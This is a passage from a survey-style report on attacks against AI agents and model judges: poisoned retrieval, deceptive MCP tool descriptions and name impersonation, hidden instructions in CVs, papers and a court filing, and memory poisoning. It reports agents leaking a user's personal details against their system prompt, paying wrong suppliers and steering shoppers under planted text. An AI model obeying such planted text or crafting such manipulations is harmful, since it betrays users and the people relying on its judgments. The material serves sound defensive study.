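Xiang and colleagues tested the defence with ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. On 100 multiple-choice questions, the small model Mistral-7B was right 81% of the time without an attack. For 71% of the questions, they could prove it would stay right whatever the planted passage contained. For short written answers to questions from the same source, the keyword version of the defence was right 71% of the time, but they could prove it would stay right for only 38% of the questions.

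In actual attacks on those written answers, the keyword version cut the success rate of attacks using false facts from 80% to 15%, and of those using orders from 66% to 15%. It works about equally well against both because it limits how many answers a planted text can affect, whatever the text contains. The keyword version took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

### Where the guarantee breaks

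The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no more than a few of the retrieved passages. When five of ten are planted, it covers no questions. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where PoisonedRAG planted almost all of the five retrieved passages, RobustRAG still cut the attack's success rate from 62% to 31%, but the system answered correctly only 43% of the time.

It also assumes that enough honest passages can each answer the question alone. That fails when the answer combines several documents, for example if one gives the supplier's category and another gives the permitted shortfall for that category. It also fails when only one document holds the rule. Four of the five passages would then lack the real rule, and one planted policy among them would tie with the real one. For a company's own rules, fetching the policy from a place that only authorised staff can edit would be safer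 than taking a vote.

Later defences are designed to lose less information. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) criticises RobustRAG for performing poorly when there is no attack and for reducing answers to keywords or token probabilities. It uses a model to detect contradictions between texts, so its guarantee depends on how well that model works and on a limit to the number of planted documents. *PRA-RAG* (2026) avoids the repeated model calls by combining passages during retrieval, and proves a limit on how far planted text can shift their overall meaning. That limit may not protect a decision, because a policy to pay and a policy to hold can differ by a single word.

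Zhang and Stadie tested a related defence that splits the archive into separate parts, makes a forecast from each and reports the median. It stopped a single fake article but failed against rewritten copies spread across the parts. A filter for fabricated passages also stopped the single article but missed a genuine article with one altered figure. Together, the two defences withstood four planted articles of either kind but failed against sixteen altered ones.

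Even without an attack, the combination changed 29% of decisions, discarded 39% of the genuine news and needed 48 model calls instead of the original system's one. Splitting the archive also requires control over the search index, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have. Such a system can use only the filter, which one altered figure can defeat.

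## Why would an agent choose the attacker's tool?

The invoice agent can catch a forged delivery entry by looking up the real one in the warehouse's system, but only if the tool it calls belongs to the warehouse. If a supplier has added its own delivery-lookup tool to the agent's list of tools, the agent may call that one, receive the number 46, and answer "pay".

An attacker could plausibly offer a tool to an agent, because many tools come from outside the company that uses them. Anyone can write an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, and several public catalogues accept submissions from strangers.

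### How an agent picks a tool

Every tool available to the agent has a name, a plain-language description, and a list of parameters, the values a call must supply. The agent's software collects these from all the connected servers and typically puts them in the system prompt, so a stranger's text ends up in the highest-ranked message. The model reads the tool list and the user's request, picks a tool, and fills in the parameters, and its choice is valid as long as the tool is on the list.

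Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, write the selection like this:

t* = argmax S(q, O, P, Meta(t)), over all tools t in the set T

Here q is the user's request, O is what the agent has seen so far, P is the system prompt, and Meta(t) is the tool's name, description and parameters. S is a score for how inclined the model is to call the tool, and the model calls whichever tool scores highest. Nobody can write a formula for S, but an attacker can estimate its effects by watching which tool a model picks.

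The attacker adds a tool to T and wants it to score highest for as many requests as possible. They can't change q, O or P, so they adjust Meta(t). The formula has no term for who published the tool or what its code does.

When a tool catalogue is large, a search step first shortlists a few tools for the model to choose from. Most of these attacks assume that the genuine tools stay on the shortlist, and try to make the model choose the attacker's tool instead. *ToolFlood* (2026) describes an attack that keeps the genuine tools off the shortlist, so the agent never sees them.

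### Orders, praise, and trial and error

The simplest malicious tool descriptions contain an instruction to choose the tool. ToolHijacker, the attack in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), splits the description into two parts, much as PoisonedRAG does with documents. One part gets the search to return the tool, and the other gets the model to choose it. The attacker tunes each part on a stand-in for the victim's system.

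Other descriptions use the language of advertising. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed paragraph that called a tool the most effective one available and cited an invented endorsement and a large number of users. The paragraph also urged the model to call the tool whenever possible, so it was partly an order. The tests covered ten jobs, such as weather forecasts and email validation, with five suitable tools for each. Without the paragraph, a tool got about 20% of the requests, as expected with five to choose from. With it, the share rose to between 38% and 90%, depending on the model.

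An attacker can also refine a description by trial and error. In ToolTweak, the attacker's model proposes a new name and description, the agent handles a batch of requests, and the model revises its proposal based on how often the agent picked the tool. After up to ten rounds, the tool's share of selections was 34–82%. The fixed paragraph did better on five of the six models, so refinement wasn't necessary to get a large effect.

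The Attractive Metadata Attack keeps several candidate descriptions in play and ranks them by

V = p + λ(p − p₀)

where p is the share of requests that the new version wins, p₀ is the share its predecessor won, and λ sets how much improvement counts. If λ is 0.5, a version that wins 60%, up from 30%, scores 0.75. It beats one that wins 70%, up from 68%, which scores 0.71. The search therefore favours descriptions that are still improving.

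Mo and colleagues tested this in ten simulated workplaces with four models. When the attacker knew the agent's field, the agent called the attacker's tool in 81–95% of cases. The agent usually completed the user's task too, so the user would have had little reason to complain. The agents gave the tool most of a made-up user's personal details, which the system prompt had told them not to disclose. When the attacker didn't know the field, success ranged from 23% for GPT-4o-mini to 83% for Gemma-3-27B.

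Here too, refinement added only a little. When the attacker knew the field, asking a model to write an attractive tool without refinement gave success rates of 72–90%, 4 to 12 points lower than with it.

### Descriptions that people don't suspect

The most thorough comparison dates from October 2026. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, set out to copy a genuine tool and write a description that beats the original but still reads like ordinary documentation. Their method, TSA, works roughly like this:

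1. A small model writes ten versions of the genuine description, most of them with a phrase urging the agent to choose the tool.
2. A stand-in agent, Llama-3.3-70B, gets a request and a menu with the genuine tool, the copy and some unrelated tools.
3. The small model learns whether the stand-in picked the genuine tool, the copy, an unrelated tool or nothing. It also gets a score for how natural each version reads, and examples of versions that worked and failed.
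4. It rewrites the descriptions, heavily if nothing has worked yet and lightly if something has, and the process repeats.

This takes about four and a half minutes per task, and the attacker needs no access to the victim's agent.

The researchers used three collections of tools. MetaTool has 199 tools, mostly old ChatGPT plugins. TSABench, which they compiled, has 144 from the official list of MCP servers. MCP-Atlas has 220 from 36 real servers, with tasks that take three to six tool calls each. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the copy over the genuine tool, and the average success rate was 83.23%.

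That average appears to cover only tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the model the attacker had practised on. On four models the attacker had not practised on (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5), the average was 81.9%, so the descriptions transferred well. The highest figure was 92.1%, for GPT-5 on TSABench.

The table compares TSA with four earlier methods on menus of ten tools. The last column comes from a study in which people ranked descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious).

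| Description | Llama, TSABench | Llama, MetaTool | Four other models | Average rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | – | – | – | 4.03 |
| Copy marked as important | 48.2% | 44.6% | 47.6% | 2.57 |
| Order, refined (ToolHijacker) | 75.2% | 83.0% | 67.7% | 2.68 |
| Advertising style | 43.3% | 45.4% | 39.3% | 3.90 |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 73.1% | 53.9% | 64.7% | 3.81 |
| TSA | 88.7% | 87.9% | 81.9% | 4.00 |

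An agent that chose at random between a genuine tool and an equally suitable copy would pick the copy half the time. Marking the copy as important or rewriting it as an advertisement had almost no effect here relative to that baseline, and 54% is only slightly above it. TSA's results are well above chance. Even with three suitable genuine tools available, where chance would be 25%, the agent picked the copy 75.9% of the time.

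The user study matters because some agents show users a tool's description and ask for approval before calling it. Twenty people ranked 20 sets of descriptions by how suspicious they seemed, with five people ranking each set. They found only the copy marked as important and the ToolHijacker description significantly more suspicious than the genuine one. With so few people, the study could have missed a small difference between TSA and genuine descriptions, but their average ranks were nearly identical, at 4.00 and 4.03.

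### Changing what the agent sends

A tool description can also change the values an agent puts into a call. If the company lets the invoice agent call a payment tool with a vendor number and an amount, a poisoned description could present one vendor number as the standard value. The agent would then call the right tool with an existing vendor number but pay the wrong supplier. The tool's code could be clean, so checking it would not reveal the attack.

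In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) define an attack that aims to make the agent call a chosen tool with parameter k set to value v, whatever the user wanted. They refined tool descriptions by trial and error and tested them on six models with 109 tasks from three benchmarks. They counted an attempt as a success only if scanners for malicious descriptions also missed it, which the scanners usually did.

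On average, the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time on MCP Security Bench, 81.5% on MCP-SafetyBench and 63.8% on MCPTox. The first two benchmarks appear to have only 16 and 18 tasks. The researchers attribute the lower rate on MCPTox to its requests, in which users state the value they want, such as a file path. But the scanners also caught a larger share of the attacks there. Without the scanners, the attack succeeded against Qwen3.8-27B on MCPTox 88.0% of the time, so stating the value may protect users less than the average suggests.

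SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in outside data, but the attack succeeded about as often against SecAlign models as against ordinary Llama models of the same size. One likely reason is that tool descriptions aren't in the part of the input that this training teaches a model to distrust.

Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B on pairs of tool calls, one with the user's value and one with the attacker's. Unlike SecAlign's original pairs, these contrast a right and a wrong answer to the same request. The attack's success rate fell from 84.4% to 37.8%. However, this partial defence also substantially reduced the model's rate of choosing the right tool when there was no attack, from 93.3% to 78.0%.

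A tool's description can also affect calls to other tools. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes tools whose descriptions contain "global rules", for example that the agent must run this tool before any other. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) points out that removing every description that mentions another tool would also remove legitimate ones, because tools sometimes need to mention each other, as in two-step verification. It would also miss descriptions that influence other calls without naming a tool. Blocking the tool that the agent wrongly called is not a reliable defence either, because that tool may be harmless and the poisoned text may be in another tool's description.

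### Two tools with one name

MCP requires every tool on a server to have a unique name, but two servers can offer tools with the same name. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) tested what happens when an attacker uses this to impersonate another provider. They connected an agent to an honest server, which had a tool that fetches and stores a dataset, and to an attacker's server, which had one tool.

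They varied whether the attacker's tool had the same name, what its description said, and whether it accepted the same parameters. They ran each of the twelve combinations 50 times per model. The table shows how often the agent called the attacker's tool in six of them.

| What matched the honest tool | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3.7 Max | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
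| Name only | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and parameters | 28% | 40% | 12% | 60% | 0% |
| Description and parameters | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Description and parameters, plus false signs of approval | 50% | 20% | 4% | 42% | 0% |
| Name, description and parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |

Giving the attacker's tool a matching name had almost no effect by itself. When everything matched, three of the models called the attacker's tool every time, even though half of the requests stressed the intended provider or the trusted destination. This is surprising, because a model with no basis for choosing between identical tools would be expected to pick the attacker's about half the time. The order in which the tools were listed may explain the result, since other tests have found that models strongly favour a particular position.

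Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked which provider the user meant (94% of the time when everything about the attacker's tool matched the real one). Asking is much safer than guessing, but an agent that processes invoices overnight has nobody to ask. Some weak imitations also worked better when the attacker supplied more tools. When the name and description matched but the parameters differed, GPT-5.4 never chose the attacker's tool if there was only one, but chose one 34% of the time when there were ten.

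### When is praise an attack?

Providers are allowed to praise their own tools, and models give that praise a lot of weight. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tools that differed in one respect. Praising a tool, such as by calling it world-class or popular with developers, raised its share of the choices by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. Adding a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised the share only about as much as adding a single superlative.

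If both tools can do the job, choosing the praised one harms the competitor but not the user. But praise also led the models to choose tools that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, nano chose the tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% of the time with praise. In one case, the request involved a 300 MB file and the praised tool could handle only 5 MB. Praise never had this effect when the tool covered the wrong region or language, perhaps because that mismatch is easier to spot.

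You can't tell from a tool description's wording alone whether it is an attack. Sneh and colleagues describe the attacker as an ordinary provider who wants more business, and compare the method to the A/B testing companies do on their own web pages. The sample description from TSA makes the mild claim that its tool is reliable, as any honest provider might.

Authority is a better test, as it was for the invoice. A provider may describe its own tool, even flatteringly, but it has no authority to order the agent to choose that tool, to decide whom the user pays, or to speak for another provider. By this test, plain praise isn't prompt injection, although a false endorsement is still a lie. A description like TSA's becomes part of an attack because of what the tool does once the agent calls it. The catalogue's owner still has good reason to limit praise, much as with product listings.

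### Neutral descriptions

One way to limit praise is to have a model rewrite every description in neutral language before the agent sees it. Sneh and colleagues tested this with the following results, where 20% would be a fair share:

| Model | Fixed paragraph | Fixed paragraph, rewritten | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, rewritten | ToolTweak, refined against rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 68.6% | 30.2% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
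| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.1% | 21.3% | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4% | 37.5% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.4% | 22.7% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 20.4% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.2% | 32.7% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |

Rewriting worked well against the fixed paragraph but much less well against ToolTweak, especially when the attacker planned for the rewriting. This may be partly because ToolTweak also changes the tool's name, which the rewriting left alone. In a separate test, Sneh and colleagues found that adding "1" or "2" to the names of two identical tools drastically changed the models' choices.

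A catalogue could instead list each tool's abilities and limits in fixed fields and leave out the sales text. In Wang's tests, this raised nano's rate of choosing the capable tool from 49% to 88% when the praised tool's limit was too low. In an earlier exploratory test of five models, a "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points for four of them. A warning in the system prompt about commercial partners affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points. A provider could still lie about a limit, so someone would have to check the fields.

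### Approved lists, signatures and identity

An approved list keeps unknown tools out of the set T. The attacks in *Spoofing the Toolbox* work only if someone installs the tool, but the researchers warn that attackers can get around such lists, as they have with lists of approved software packages. The list also depends on reviewers catching malicious tools, and TSA's descriptions are hard to tell from genuine ones.

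A tool can also change after approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes servers that pass a review with harmless descriptions and later swap in poisoned ones, and notes that agents' software doesn't alert users to the change. Pinning addresses this by having the company store a fingerprint of the approved definition, so that its software can reject the tool if the definition no longer matches. Enforcing this while an agent is running is a separate problem.

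An attacker can impersonate a trusted company by copying a tool's name, description and parameters exactly and putting the company's name in the description. To address this, *ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign their tool definitions so that software can verify who wrote them. Anbiaee and colleagues similarly recommend tying every tool to a verified provider, with signed definitions and permanent identifiers. They measured the problem but didn't test this remedy. The company running the invoice agent could go further and have its software send every delivery lookup to the warehouse's server, so the model doesn't choose the provider.

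A valid signature doesn't make a tool safe. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool did its job but also kept documents from earlier calls and hid them in later requests to a server it was allowed to contact. A security program from Meta blocked the tool from sending data to a forbidden server but missed this leak in every trial.

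Their own defence runs each call in fresh copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination is allowed to see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while other defences leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. But their defence protects only against leaks, so it wouldn't stop a lookup tool that returns 46 when the warehouse received 40.

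## How do products, applicants and papers sway the models that judge them?

Sellers, job applicants and researchers, like tool providers, write the text that a model uses to judge them, and they gain from a good result. This happens when models rank products, screen CVs or review papers.

Ten CVs can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, all of them valid, so to show that planted text did harm, a tester needs to compare the result with a judgement the text did not influence. This could be the model's own ranking without the text, the view of experienced recruiters, or a best option that the tester built into the exercise.

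### Products and search answers

The early experiments date from 2024. As Wang and colleagues recount, Pfrommer and colleagues changed how a conversational search engine ranked its sources by planting text in product pages. Nestaas and colleagues similarly used websites and plugin documentation to bias a model towards the attacker's product. Both teams measured the model's preferences but not whether customers would follow them.

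Most current shopping assistants work in two stages, first retrieving products and then choosing among them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) gives the examples of Amazon's Rufus, which retrieves some products and then reasons over them, and Google's AI Mode, which searches 50 billion listings before making suggestions. A seller's text can matter at both stages, but most tests cover only the second, where the model picks from a shortlist of perhaps six or eight products.

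*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured what affects that pick when nobody is attacking. An agent chose a product from a simulated shop page, and the researchers estimated a coefficient *b* for each product feature. A feature multiplies the odds of a product being chosen by *e*ᵇ. The shop's "Overall Pick" badge had a coefficient of 2.183 in September 2025, so it multiplied the odds by about 8.9. The table gives the multipliers for some of the other features.

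| Feature | Ordinary instructions | Told to ignore position | Told to ignore position and put price first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | × 8.9 | × 4.4 | × 1.3 |
| Top row of the page | × 1.9 | × 1.5 | × 0.8 |
| "Sponsored" label | × 0.8 | × 0.7 | × 0.8 |
| Half the price | × 3.9 | × 4.1 | × 98 |

With ordinary instructions, the badge raised a product's odds of being chosen more than halving its price did. A product with the badge could cost three times as much as an identical one without it and still have the same odds. The shop awards the badge, so a seller can't simply claim it, but these figures suggest how much a convincing imitation in a product description might help. The effects also change quickly. In August 2025, the top row had multiplied the odds by only 1.4.

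*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents a simulated market that puts a price on a bad choice. Agents acting for up to 100 customers search among 300 restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' own agents, and pay for an order. The customer's benefit is

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice what such an order usually costs. Suppose a meal usually costs $10. The right meal at $9 gives the customer 2 × 10 − 9 = $11 of utility, and a meal without the outdoor table they wanted gives −$9. Both are valid purchases.

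Even without any manipulation, the customers' total utility fell when the researchers gave the agents 100 search results instead of three. It fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents tended to accept early offers, so a business could gain just by answering first. This tendency may also explain part of the drop.

### Assistants that make the first suggestion

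A proactive agent offers help before anyone asks. Wang and colleagues tested whether a seller could use such an agent to reach a customer the seller knew nothing about. They wrote 144 situations in which a user, played by another model, could choose one of three products or services. The seller could write only in its own product's record.

The planted text instructed the agent to keep this product as the main subject, connect it with whatever was in the user's notes, and offer follow-up help with it. The text contained no private information or false claims about the product. The agent had permission to read the notes and used them to supply the personal reasons for favoring the product.

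GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models took turns as the user. The table shows the averages in three existing test environments.

| Environment | Recommended, neutral text | Recommended, planted text | User chose it, neutral text | User chose it, planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE (agent can read the user's notes) | 42.9% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL (agent first decides whether to step in) | 47.5% | 95.6% | 15.9% | 62.8% |
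| ProPerSim (agent retrieves memories of the user) | 36.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Users chose the product much more often when the agent gave them personal reasons to. When GPT-5 played both roles in PARE, users chose the product 43.8% of the time if the planted text only kept it in focus, and 79.9% if the text also told the agent to connect the product with the user's notes. When the text told the agent to offer follow-up help instead of making that connection, the rate was 34.0%.

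The product always met the user's basic requirements, even when it was worse and more expensive than the alternatives. In a separate test with 43 saved proposals, the simulated users rejected every offer whose configuration didn't match their needs, however long the pitch was. So the attack seems to work for steering someone between acceptable options, but much less well for selling them something useless. Real people may be harder to persuade than models simulating them. In 25 longer conversations about topics such as volunteering and recurring commitments, full approvals rose only from two to six.

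### Papers that address their reviewer

Developers also use models as judges, for example to decide which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The judge returns a grade or a letter, and whoever wrote the answer can include text meant for the judge. Luo and colleagues showed how easily such text can work by attacking applications built on the fast model Jev.

The best-known attempts come from scientific publishing. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports that hidden text turned up in June 2025 in various papers on arXiv, a public repository. The text was an instruction to any model reviewing the paper to write a purely positive review. Most venues forbid reviewers from pasting in a model's output, but *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) cites evidence that reviewers do it anyway, so some authors may have seen the hidden text as a trap for lazy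 reviewers.

It is less clear that the text worked. *Publish to Perish* describes a small test of the known wording on two papers. The model had already given them average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without the text, so there was little room for improvement. It also kept listing weaknesses despite the instruction not to.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) ran into the same difficulty with papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected. The researchers added white text to each paper's conclusion, but the unaltered papers already scored above the borderline for acceptance. They suggest, plausibly, that authors often improve a rejected paper before posting it publicly. One of the reviewing systems also cut papers off before the conclusion, so text hidden there would not have affected its review. The researchers had to paste the planted text into its input by hand.

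Other results are much stronger. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that hidden text can raise average scores from 5.34 to 7.99, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites tests that brought acceptance scores close to 100% in susceptible models. But in the first paper's own trial, the same hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. The effect evidently depends on the model, the reviewer's request, and whether the text reaches the model.

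Conferences have responded to both authors' and reviewers' conduct. ICLR's 2026 policy classifies hidden instructions to a model as research misconduct. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) notes that CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, cautions reviewers against using language models. A few other venues are trying out model-assisted review. The rule for authors is easier to enforce because the hidden text stays in the file as evidence. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* notes that neither people nor detection software can reliably recognise a review written by a model without also accusing many honest reviewers.

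### One sentence in a CV

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), Baxi, Xu and colleagues had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added one sentence to one CV. The sentence was either praise for the applicant as exceptionally well qualified or an instruction to rank the applicant first, whatever the CVs contained.

In some pools, all ten applicants had five years of experience, and in others, half of them had ten years. The table shows how many places the CV with the added sentence gained on average.

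| Applicant with the added sentence | Model | Places gained, praise | Places gained, order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Five years, against some with ten | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Five years, against some with ten | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Ten equally qualified applicants have an average starting rank of 5.5, so the average gain can't exceed 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, even praise alone produced a gain close to that limit. In the mixed pools, the less experienced applicants start at an average rank of 8 if the model ranks experience first, so a gain of 6.5 places puts them at about 1.5. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates "occasionally" overtook stronger ones, which seems to understate the effect of giving DeepSeek-V3.2 an instruction.

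The advantage shrank as more applicants used the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, it had nearly disappeared once about eight of the ten CVs contained it. Even a small advantage could still hurt the honest applicants, because ranks in a pool of ten always add up to 55. If eight applicants gained half a place each, the other two would lose two places each.

### Invented experience and lowered requirements

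In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model label 150 pairs, each made up of a real LinkedIn profile and a real job advertisement, as "not a match", "potential match" or "strong match". They then hid one of four kinds of text in the profile: an order to accept the candidate, a list of keywords from the advertisement, an invented job, or a notice that the employer had lowered its requirements. They counted an attack as successful if the label went up.

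| Model | Order | Keywords | Invented job | Lowered requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |

The notice about requirements was the strongest attack on most models. It states a false rule, like the bogus spam criteria in *Reasoning Hijacking*, but it also included orders to accept everyone, so the test doesn't isolate the rule's effect. More reasoning made GPT-5 mini much more resistant. The rates for minimal reasoning are odd because a list of keywords worked as well as an order, so the model may have reacted to any added text at that setting. The models also ran at their default settings, which involve some randomness,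 so a few labels would have risen without an attack.

To test whether the attacks promoted clearly unsuitable candidates, Mu and colleagues had three people with hiring experience label 61 of the pairs. All three rejected the same 19. Without planted text, the models rejected these candidates 94.7% of the time. With it, the models upgraded 42.2% of these candidates to a potential or strong match, averaged over all models and attacks.

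The defences can also hurt honest applicants. The best combination of extra training and a warning in the prompt cut the success rate of the false notice from 80.9% to 41.1%, but it also cut the share of unmanipulated applications that the model accepted from 46.2% to 26.8%.

### What real CVs contain

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their software looked for text a reader wouldn't notice, such as white or one-point type, and a model then judged whether each passage had been hidden deliberately. The model flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%. A manual check suggested that about 86% of such flags were correct.

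In the set with the oldest CVs, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers began to notice.

More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instructions. Most had hidden lists of skills, and others had invented experience or requirements copied from the advertisement. This makes sense if the employer's software first extracts skills and experience into separate fields, because an instruction to hire the applicant fits none of them and would probably be dropped. Text without instructions is also hard to detect by its wording. PromptArmor, a detector that uses a model to check whether a text contains an injection, found only 7 of 100 confirmed cases.

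Some of this is arguably not prompt injection, since an applicant who hid keywords in 2019 was probably trying to fool an ordinary keyword search. Zhang and colleagues also had no record of who got an interview, so nobody knows whether any of the hidden text worked.

### Hidden text in a court filing

In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed motions in a Connecticut court with instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reading the document to agree with it. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* confirms this from the filings, which its reporters downloaded from the court's website. Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) quotes the court's decision of 6 August at length.

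The court had noticed unexplained white space. Judge Walter Spader wrote that the hidden text had no effect because the court doesn't use AI to review filings, but that the attempt was still wrong. The plaintiff called the hidden text an audit of the court's systems and added more after a warning. The judge let the case continue but revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically.

In a single trial with one product, 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When asked about hidden text, it said it had noticed the text and ignored it.

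Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe this as apparently the first US decision to punish such an attack on a court. Brazilian courts had already dealt with similar attempts. One court fined two lawyers for using invisible text to instruct its AI tools not to challenge their petition, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). In a case in Bahia, the court's AI system detected the attempt, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

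### Is this only marketing, or lying?

Some of the tactics used to sway models are old. Sellers have long exaggerated and applicants have long lied, and human judges have often believed them. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that white text on a white page is an old trick for climbing the search rankings. *Magentic Marketplace* includes five manipulation tactics for businesses. Three would be familiar to any advertiser (invented awards, invented customer reviews and scare stories about competitors), and only the other two plant instructions for the model.

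The sentence of praise in Baxi and colleagues' test could appear in an ordinary cover letter. If it lifts an applicant almost to the top of the ranking, the obvious problem is the model doing the judging. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a proposed defence for CV screening, accordingly excludes visible false claims from its definition of the attack and treats them as a problem of truthfulness.

Human judges don't set a very high standard either. Mu and colleagues' three annotators all agreed on the label for only 20 of the 61 pairs.

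But a person can at least see a lie told to them. A recruiter who reads about a degree can ask for the certificate. If the degree is mentioned only in hidden white type, the recruiter sees a high score and has no claim to check. Spader similarly argued of the court filing that the other side must be able to see and answer whatever might influence the decision, and that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". The plaintiff could have addressed the court's AI in visible text.

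The proactive agents in Wang and colleagues' tests hide the seller in a different way. The pitch comes from the shopper's own assistant, with reasons drawn from the shopper's notes, and the shopper may never see the text that prompted it. The shopper may therefore not know to discount the pitch, as they could if it came from a salesperson they knew worked for the shop.

Software can remove much of the invisible text by keeping only what a reader would see on the page. Barach says this leaves the attacker with a dilemma, because every planted text that escaped detection in the *ResumeShield* benchmark was visible. (The benchmark uses a simple program in place of a language model, so its success rates aren't evidence about real screening.) An employer who removes invisible text still has to deal with visible lies, but a recruiter can question those.

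A misleading CV can also fool more employers when they all use the same model. Suppose it fools three human recruiters in ten, and the applicant writes to five employers whose recruiters decide independently. The chance that it fools all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the five employers use the same model in the same way, a text that works on one will probably work on the rest. Using different models offers some protection, because their judgments can differ widely. On the same 463 pairs, without any attack, one model in Mu and colleagues' study accepted 80.3% of candidates and another accepted 19.9%. Much of that protection is lost if most employers buy their screening from the same few companies.

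Applicants can run a CV and a job advertisement through a model as often as they like and keep the wording that scores best, which they can't do with a human recruiter. They usually won't know which model or prompt the employer uses, but that may not matter much, because descriptions tuned on one model transferred well to others in *Spoofing the Toolbox*.

Researchers have also built attacks for someone who controls only one of several inputs, such as an applicant whose CV is one of many. ObliInjection, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, tunes the planted text to work wherever it appears among the inputs. Automated searches like this often produce text that looks like nonsense to a person. Zhang and colleagues found no such text in the real CVs, where all the hidden text was readable. But their software looks only for hidden text, so it would miss an applicant who tested many versions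 of an ordinary-looking paragraph and submitted the best one as visible text.

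## What changes when planted text is stored and read later?

So far, the invoice agent has read the planted text while making the decision it affects. Many agents also save notes for later, so a supplier could make a false claim in March and profit from it in May, on an invoice that contains nothing suspicious. Planting text in an agent's stored memory is called memory poisoning.

### Where the text waits

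An assistant's memory of its user holds preferences, contacts and standing instructions. OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs continuously, keeps these in text files that it edits itself.

Other agents save records of past work. Each record pairs a request with the steps the agent took, and the agent imitates the records most similar to a new request when it arrives.

Planted text can also be stored in business records such as support tickets, customer notes and calendar entries. Outsiders write much of what these records contain, and an agent may read it months later inside the company's own system. The experiments closest to this case use emails and calendar invitations.

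Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways that text gets into an agent's memory:

- Someone's text orders the agent to save something, and the agent obeys.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant.
- The model summarises its work when the context fills up or the session ends.
- The agent turns a finished task into a procedure for next time.

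Only the first of these needs an order.

### From a March email to a May payment

Suppose the invoice agent also handles suppliers' emails.

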